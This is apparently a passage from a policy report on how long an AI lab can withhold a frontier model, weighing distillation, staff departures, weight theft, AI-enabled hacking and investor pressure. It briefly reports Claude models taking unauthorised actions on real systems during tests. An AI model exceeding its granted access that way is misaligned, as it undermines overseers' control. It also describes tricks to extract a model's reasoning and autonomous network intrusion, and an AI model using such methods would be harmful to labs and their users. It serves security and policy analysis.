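Whether Anthropic's restriction lasted three weeks or more than six months therefore depends on its purpose. If Anthropic wanted to be the only company with such a capability, OpenAI ended that advantage almost at once. If the aim was to give defenders a head start, GPT-5.5 shortened the head start but did not end it, as an open-weight model of the same strength would have, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and OpenAI could cut off abusers.

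### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

All of these measurements compare models that testers can access, which usually excludes a held system. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, the open models would have appeared closer to the frontier in April than they were. A follower can also appear further behind than it is, because it may have an unreleased model of its own. A lab can only guess what its rivals have in reserve, so it may overestimate its lead when deciding how long to wait.

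Another weakness of counting months is that it includes only gaps that have already closed. Ihle measures how long an open model takes to reach a score that a closed model reached earlier, so the average omits any score that no open model has reached yet, however long the wait has been. The UK institute's estimate of four to seven months likewise compares open models with closed ones from November 2025 to February 2026. The institute warns that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The average gap is therefore a poor guide for the systems a lab is most likely to hold back, which are those that represent a jump of this kind.

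Tests can also become too easy to show a difference. Mythos Preview solved all six of the UK institute's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Once a leader scores close to 100%, a follower can catch up in score while the leader keeps improving in ways the test can't measure.

An average score across many subjects is a poor guide to the particular ability that made a lab hesitate. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a set of expert science problems, slightly above Opus 4.6 and close to GPT-5.5's 79%. On difficult hacking challenges, it scored 32%, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. If a lab holds back a system because of its hacking ability, the hacking comparison is the relevant one. Neither comparison would be of much use for a system that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

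Some errors make followers look weaker than they are. The UK institute did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave every model the same allowance of text, even though the open ones were far cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, but repeated attempts do not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

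A rival can also match a capability on a benchmark without being able to offer it to many people. Taboga describes how demand for Kimi K3 soon exceeded Moonshot AI's computing power, and the company had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers. A shortage like this can delay the spread of a closed model by weeks or months. It delays an open-weight model much less, because other companies can run the model on their own machines once they have the weights.

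## Knowledge that leaks, and the staff who carry it

The catch-up formula lumps together everything a follower learns from the leader. A follower can learn that a capability exists, roughly how the leader achieved it, and the details that made the method work. If it can use the system, it can also collect the system's answers and train on them. Holding the system back cuts off those answers, but the other three kinds of knowledge can still leak through staff, suppliers and mistakes.

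### News that something is possible

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for about a month when the public first heard of it. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of the model in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with some early customers, and called it "a step change" and its most capable so far. It officially announced the model about two weeks later.

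Rivals learn from news like this that a goal is reachable, which makes spending money on it less risky. The draft announcement also hinted at the method by describing the model as larger than Anthropic's previous best. OpenAI probably gained little from the news, because it was already far along with GPT-5.5. A developer further behind might gain more, since it has less computing power and cannot try every promising direction, but nobody seems to have measured this.

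### The general method

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. Taboga finds it broadly level with o1 in mathematics and science. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost only about $294,000 in computing power, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the base model, so the general method was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model.

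The four months do not show how much time OpenAI's announcement saved DeepSeek, which may already have been working on similar ideas and may have had help from American models. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek had been distilling such models since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1. But most of the models the agencies list, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1 and can only have helped with later versions. The list does not include o1. Unless the list is incomplete, DeepSeek probably owed more to the published idea and its own engineering than to copying o1's answers.

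A published method may give a follower only a one-time boost. A chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three when DeepSeek's R1 appeared, then grew to about nine by November 2025. This would fit a follower that absorbs one big idea and then falls behind again while the leader works on the next. A lab that holds back a system built on a new idea therefore has good reason to keep the idea secret too.

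### The details that make it work

A general description leaves out most of what a developer needs, such as which data to use and in what proportions, and which settings keep a large training run stable. A rival has to find these out by trial and error, which takes months and a great deal of computing power.

Five days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explains that the code was for the "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release, and it had made a similar mistake in February 2025. The leak did not include any model weights, and knowing how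 Anthropic gets good work out of a capable model is less useful to a rival that does not have one.

A breach at Mercor may have exposed more valuable knowledge. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company confirmed the breach on 2 April 2026, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the attackers may have obtained details of how leading labs train their models. Because several competing labs used Mercor, a single breach could expose all of them, however careful each had been with its own staff.

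There is no public evidence that a rival built a better model because of either incident. This is weak reassurance, since a rival that did so would have every reason to hide it.

### Training on the system's answers

A developer distils a strong model by sending it many questions or tasks and training a weaker model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The most useful answers include the strong model's reasoning, which teaches the weaker model how to reach a result. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's work or write practice tasks for it.

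Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have used resellers and fake accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Several of those campaigns were much larger. The daily averages below are calculated from that report's totals.

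| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

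These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as an argument for them. SCSP treats Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations. The American security agencies make similar accusations, though, and go further, calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

How much time distillation saves is much less clear than how often it happens. The agencies describe development times as "significantly shorter" but don't say by how many months. SCSP points out that benchmark scores don't show how much of Chinese developers' gains came from distillation and how much from their own engineering. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much time was saved either, because a few thousand well-chosen ones may teach a model more than a million routine ones.

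Distillation can start soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out less than seven weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot had little time to collect and use the data.

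Rivals cannot distil a held-back system because they cannot query it, but they can still distil the lab's older models and those of other labs, and they look for the easiest target. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model, because its staff judged the safeguards there to be weaker. If one lab holds back a capability and another sells it, rivals can learn it from the second lab.

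A lab that has to release a model can still make distillation harder. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Distillers keep looking for ways around such measures. One developer sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract its reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

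### How restricted access reopens the channel

Giving a withheld system to selected partners lets some outsiders query it. Up to September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil its two restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, while its generally available models were under constant attack. This is good evidence that restricting access helps prevent distillation, although Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed.

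Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it regularly for about two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group worked out where to find the model partly from information stolen in the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

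About 40 companies had official access, and thousands of their employees could probably use the model. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak on this scale was bound to happen. He also inferred that China must already have access, which is a guess. The forum's members do not seem to have distilled the model or used it for attacks.

Even a few accounts could collect a useful amount of data. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent Claude nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Five accounts working at that rate for two weeks would gather about 60,000 answers. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek's whole campaign came to 150,000. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the big campaigns collected.

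A lab with 40 partners knows who they are and should spot heavy, repetitive use much more easily than it would among millions of customers. It also has to watch the software its partners use. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged what passed through them. If a partner uses a restricted model through an app that keeps such logs, a rival may be able to buy the answers without having access to the model.

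### What a departing researcher knows

Research papers mostly report what worked. Someone who helped build a system also knows what failed, which small experiments predict the results of large ones, and which expensive data turned out to be useless. This knowledge can save a rival many failed training runs, and the researcher can take all of it to a new job without copying any files.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and start work at its closest competitor the next day. English law allows reasonable non-compete clauses, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some staff in London from joining rivals for up to a year. That is a long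 time compared with the gaps between the leading labs, so a lab outside California may be able to protect a system it is holding back in a way its Californian rivals cannot.

Competition for researchers became unusually intense in 2025. That summer, Meta hired dozens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies for a new laboratory, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million. Its hires included people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. The competition continued in January 2026, when Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI.

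Meta's hiring is the closest thing to a test of how much departing staff help a rival. About nine months after the hiring, Meta released Muse Spark, which was only a few points behind the leaders. Meta's previous models had been much further behind, so the new researchers may well have helped it close most of the gap. But Meta also had enormous computing power and spent heavily on other things, and nobody knows how Muse Spark would have turned out without the new researchers. Hiring on this scale still did not bring Meta level with the leaders within nine months.

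There seems to be no published estimate of how many months a lab gains by hiring a rival's researcher. The diffusion rate in *Agreements Have a Clock* combines staff departures with every other channel, so it doesn't isolate their effect. What departing staff know loses value over time. A researcher who left OpenAI in mid-2025 could tell Meta how OpenAI built models then, not how it built them a year later. The most damaging departures for a lab planning a hold are therefore those just before or during it.

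### What trade-secret law can prevent

Trade-secret law applies even where non-compete clauses don't apply. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the chatbot Grok, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reported.

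xAI then narrowed its case to a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had developed Grok 4, because OpenAI was struggling to match Grok's reasoning and reinforcement learning, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to take them, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported.

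According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. If it were, almost any job interview could lead to a lawsuit. But these conversations also give rivals an easy way to learn which methods work, so her reasoning affects every lab.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes another problem xAI would have faced if the case had continued. The company would have had to prove that a particular stolen file or method shaped something inside OpenAI's models. Nobody can tell from a model's weights where its developers got their ideas. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in the commentary, says that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their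 own.

Courts are more willing to act against the person who takes the files. In a separate case, xAI obtained a temporary restraining order against Li, and Beck Reed Riden notes that the court thought xAI's claim was likely to succeed. The threat of such an order probably discourages people from copying documents and code, which preserve details better than memory does, but it does much less to stop them from using what they remember.

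Lawsuits are also slow. Nine months passed between xAI's first complaint and the final dismissal, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had used anything. With the best open models only four to eight months behind, a lab that sued over a leak and won would probably receive damages after the hold had failed.

### Fewer people in the know

A lab can prevent some leaks by telling fewer people about a project. Under need-to-know rules, each employee sees only the parts that their own work requires. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, only staff it had admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Rumours about the project still reached the press months before o1's preview, but the details seem to have stayed inside the company for longer.

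The more people know how a lab built a system, the more likely it is that one of them will leave while the lab is holding the system back. Suppose 50 people know, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that at least one of them leaves during a six-month hold is about 93%. If only ten people know, it is about 41%. These figures assume that people leave independently, but a rival may hire several members of a team at once. Also, not everyone who leaves joins a competitor.

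Compartments are less effective against leaks through other channels. They would not have stopped somebody at Anthropic from packaging the wrong files, and they do not protect what a supplier already knows. A lab can cut off a supplier, as Meta did with Mercor, but then it has to find its training data elsewhere.

Secrecy also slows the lab's own work. Researchers who cannot talk to one another repeat experiments that have already failed for their colleagues, and they miss ideas that would have come from combining their results. This matters a great deal if the lab is holding the system back to do safety research. Suppose that research takes 12 months and rivals also need 12 months to catch up. In the earlier example, halving diffusion gives the lab about four more months. If the rules that achieve this also slow the safety work by a quarter, the work takes 16 months and the lab has gained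 nothing. Compartments alone could hardly halve diffusion, since rivals would still be distilling the lab's released models.

A lab can avoid part of this problem by protecting some kinds of knowledge more strictly than others. Safety researchers need to run the system, examine its behaviour and perhaps look inside it. They rarely need the full recipe for training it, which is what a rival would most want. But anyone investigating why a model behaves dangerously may need to know how the lab trained it.

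Outside scrutiny is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Every outsider who tested Mythos Preview before its announcement could have leaked information about it. If a lab drops outside testing to keep its secret, it alone decides whether the system is safe and whether holding it back is achieving anything. Need-to-know rules can also leave the lab's own employees with too little information to recognise a danger and warn others. A few vetted testers would add little risk of leaks, but they would need enough access to form their own judgement, including access to the training details the lab most wants to protect.

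## Theft of the model itself

A rival that learns how a lab built its system, whether from former staff or from leaked documents, still has to train its own, but a thief who copies the weights can skip that step. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also has to know the model's architecture, or basic structure, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

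In the catch-up formula, theft cuts the gap to zero in a day. After that, the thief's copy stays the same while the lab builds better systems. In the simple example, a leader that kept developing at full speed would regain half its old advantage in about five months, or later if the stolen system sped up the thief's research. But the thief would still have the system the lab was trying to hold back.

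The thief is also not bound by the lab's decision to hold the model back. As with an open-weight model, the lab cannot enforce safeguards on the stolen copy or cut off people who abuse it. The damage depends on who the thief is. A spy agency would probably keep the system to itself, leaving ordinary companies some time to fix their software. A criminal who posted the weights online would end the hold at once.

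Weights are easier to guard than ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of a lab's insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and a lab can track every copy and watch for unusually large transfers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

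| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of the few operations they treat as top priorities |

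RAND's level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. RAND also lists 38 ways to get at weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins, and warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

In 2024, RAND judged that security level 5 was not yet possible. It expected some of the work to take years and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a national programme to reach that level. A first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. A lab that starts this work only once it has a dangerous system will probably not finish during the hold.

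The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where the labs stand

*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that labs do not say publicly which of these levels they have reached. The speaker adds that some developers still had weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Even RAND's level 2 requires a lab to keep weights only on servers.

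Anthropic's framework comes closest to describing an attacker. In May 2025, the company introduced protections called ASL-3, which aim to stop most attempts to steal model weights. At the time, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and certain insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. This protection is close to RAND's level 3 against outsiders but below it against insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists weight security among its ASL-3 protections.

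In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed a significant risk with a model of that capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Those more capable models are the ones a lab is most likely to hold back.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate it. These recommendations do not show what the company has achieved. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had expanded the testing of its security controls to suit Astra's capabilities, but it did not name a level.

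On this evidence, a leading lab can probably keep out most criminals but should not count on keeping out a state that makes stealing its model a priority.

### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, which a lab holding back a system does not have to do.

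Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, but no model weights. He copied them over about a year, longer than most holds that labs are likely to attempt.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Sophisticated intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab might keep holding back a system that a foreign government already has.

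### What a hold changes

RAND describes five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public service, and copies that run on another organisation's machines. A hold removes the last two. Without millions of customers to serve, the lab can run the system on fewer machines and give fewer people access to it. Under the strictest hold, nobody would use the system, so the lab could store the weights on a network with no outside connection, as level 5 requires for weights that are not in use.

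Most holds are less strict. Safety researchers may need to look inside the system, which takes closer access than any customer gets. RAND suggests giving them tools for working with the weights that don't allow copying. Some of its experts wanted to cut authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A lab that also uses the system for everyday programming puts it back on many machines. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

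A hold also makes the weights more valuable. When a model is on sale, a rival can pay to use it or distil it. If the lab releases nothing, a rival has to steal the system or build its own. Spies who hear about the hold know which lab to target, and a state that would normally try only routinely may make the theft a top priority. The lab would then need level 5 protection instead of level 4.

### How the risk builds up over time

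The longer a lab holds back a model, the more time attackers have to steal it. If the chance of theft is 2% each month, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of no theft in t months is 0.98 to the power of t, which is about 78% for one year and 62% for two. The other rates in this table are also invented.

| Monthly chance of theft | No theft in one year | No theft in two years |
|---|---|---|
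| 2% throughout | 78% | 62% |
| 2% for six months, then 1% | 83% | 74% |
| 2% at first, doubling over each year | 71% | 36% |

To have a 90% chance of avoiding theft for two years, the lab would have to keep the monthly risk below about 0.44%. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. Ten independent groups with a 0.2% chance each would together produce roughly the 2% risk in the example.

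The calculation assumes a known risk of 2% every month, but a lab does not know how good its security is. Suppose its true monthly risk is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The average at the start is still 2%, but the chance of getting through two years without a theft rises to 69%, because a lab with perfect security stays safe however long it waits. Each month without a theft is also some evidence that the security works, provided the lab would notice a theft.

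### Attack is getting cheaper

The last row of the table assumes that attackers improve faster than the lab's defences. Attackers' tools are improving. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months just three months earlier, and that newer models have exceeded the projections. The chance of theft may not rise at the same rate, because hacking is only one way to steal weights.

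According to the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts in April. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger controls and no planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into this network without human help in every run they completed.

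GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in these simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

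The test was easier than a real theft. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A thief would also have to get terabytes of data out of a lab without setting off an alarm, which is a different task from breaking in.

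The safeguards on the public versions will protect labs only for a while. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, anyone with enough computing power could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, with no safeguards. A two-year hold that began in December 2026 would then have about a year and a half left.

By making hacking easier, AI probably helps the strongest states, which already employ thousands of skilled people, less than it helps everyone else. Nevo expects it to strengthen attackers with few resources in particular. RAND defined its security levels by what each kind of attacker could do in 2024. If a criminal gang can now do what only a state could do then, a lab that has not improved its defences since 2024 has in effect dropped a level.

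### Paying for security with time

According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Dario Amodei said Anthropic put off pretraining its next model because it needed to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

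The company had already done something similar in the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could leave.

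Improving security before training makes sense because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as the first good snapshot exists, months before the lab could release the model. But the work takes time that the lab may need later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead and its rivals keep going, a six-week delay could use up half of its lead. A lab can accept that loss if it would otherwise lose the whole lead to theft, though no outsider can tell how much safer the six weeks will make the weights.

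### What defenders gain

Better AI helps defenders too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects it to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. A lab holding back the world's best hacking system is unusually well placed to defend itself, because it can search its own network for flaws with a tool its attackers don't have. It can also repair its own computers much faster than millions of companies can repair theirs.

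A lab can extend this advantage to its suppliers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview's partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use it to look for flaws in their own products. AI labs run on software and rented computers from companies like these, so the repairs make the labs safer too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that such tight restrictions keep the tool from most of the people who need to strengthen their defences. This is a good argument against a long hold meant to protect society, but it is weaker when the aim is to protect the lab's own weights, since the lab can choose the partners it depends on most.

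Finding flaws is also quicker than fixing them. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the partners' programme found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, and thinks that defence still lags far behind attack. Until a flaw is fixed, an attacker with a similar model may find it too, and OpenAI took only weeks to match Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore lose their exclusive use of a new capability before they have fixed most of the flaws.

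The Zero Energy test cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because nobody was defending the network. An AI system that constantly watched for intruders might have stopped some of the attacks. It would help less against an employee whose job involves moving weights between machines, and the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

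## Pressure to release from investors, customers and staff

A lab that keeps its weights secure can still release a system earlier than planned, because it depends on people who want the system on the market. Investors want a return, and customers may move to a rival with a better model. Employees often own shares whose value depends on sales. Very few of them can legally order a release, but they can make withholding the system expensive, and a lab that runs short of money or researchers will not stay ahead for long.

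Outsiders can see these pressures most clearly at Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its prospectus, a Form S-1, describes its income, debts and ownership.

### Bills that fall due during a hold

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion more.

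Anthropic's own suppliers are much harder to leave. Estimates of how much it has committed to pay them vary because they count different agreements. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites The Information's estimate of up to $517 billion for computing agreements made in the eleven months to August 2026. A confidential draft of the prospectus put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, most of it impossible to cancel, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). The largest figure, $900.9 billion, covers all purchases and leases (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.

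Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the three companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre would postpone the payments, but delaying a model's release would not.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he plans for growth near the 10th percentile, where only about one outcome in ten would be worse. This caution leaves Anthropic some room to hold back a system, since slow growth affects its accounts the same way whether or not it chose to grow slowly.

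Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors are betting on the labs moving fast and will not let them slow down. Whether that is true depends on how long a lab delays release.

### What a three-month hold could cost

Suppose Anthropic has a much better model ready and keeps it off the market for three months. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments, or from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus.

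| Input | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter before the hold | $16.8 billion | Third quarter of 2026, from Mowshowitz |
| Revenue growth in three months with a release | 45% | Third-quarter growth, from Mowshowitz; assumed to continue |
| Revenue growth in three months with a hold | None | Assumed |
| Computing bills for three months | $17.7 billion | A quarter of the $70.7 billion in EconoTimes; assumed to fall due evenly |
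| Wages and other costs for three months | $3 billion | Assumed |
| Cash at the start | $131 billion | Mowshowitz |

If Anthropic released the system, it would take in $24.4 billion and have $3.7 billion left after paying its costs. If it held the system back, it would take in $16.8 billion and fall $3.9 billion short. Holding back would therefore cost $7.6 billion, or more than $80 million a day, and about $9.2 billion if a tenth of existing revenue also went to rivals. Anthropic owes the computing bills either way, so it would lose nearly as much cash as revenue, although its researchers could use the idle machines.

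Anthropic could afford the $3.9 billion shortfall, which is about 3% of its cash. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, to learn whether it would cause a financial crisis. On these numbers, a delay would not cause one at Anthropic.

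A two-year hold would be far more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic released nothing better in that time and lost a tenth of its revenue every quarter. Based on EconoTimes' figures, its computing bills would average about $117 billion a year from the second year to the end of 2030. If the second year's bills matched that average, Anthropic would spend about $126 billion more than it earned over the two years, almost all the cash it had before the share sale. If revenue stayed flat instead, the shortfall would be just under $80 billion. A lab in trouble could resell some of its capacity or renegotiate, but from a weak position. Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work than against a hold of a few months.

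### What customers do in the meantime

The assumption that sales stop growing during a hold is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for most of the second quarter of 2026. The figures above imply revenue of about $11.6 billion that quarter, roughly two and a half times the first quarter's. Particle News reports similar growth, with annualised revenue rising from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. Anthropic was still improving the models it did sell, so this growth shows that a lab can hold back its best system while selling weaker ones, but not that it could stop releasing new models altogether.

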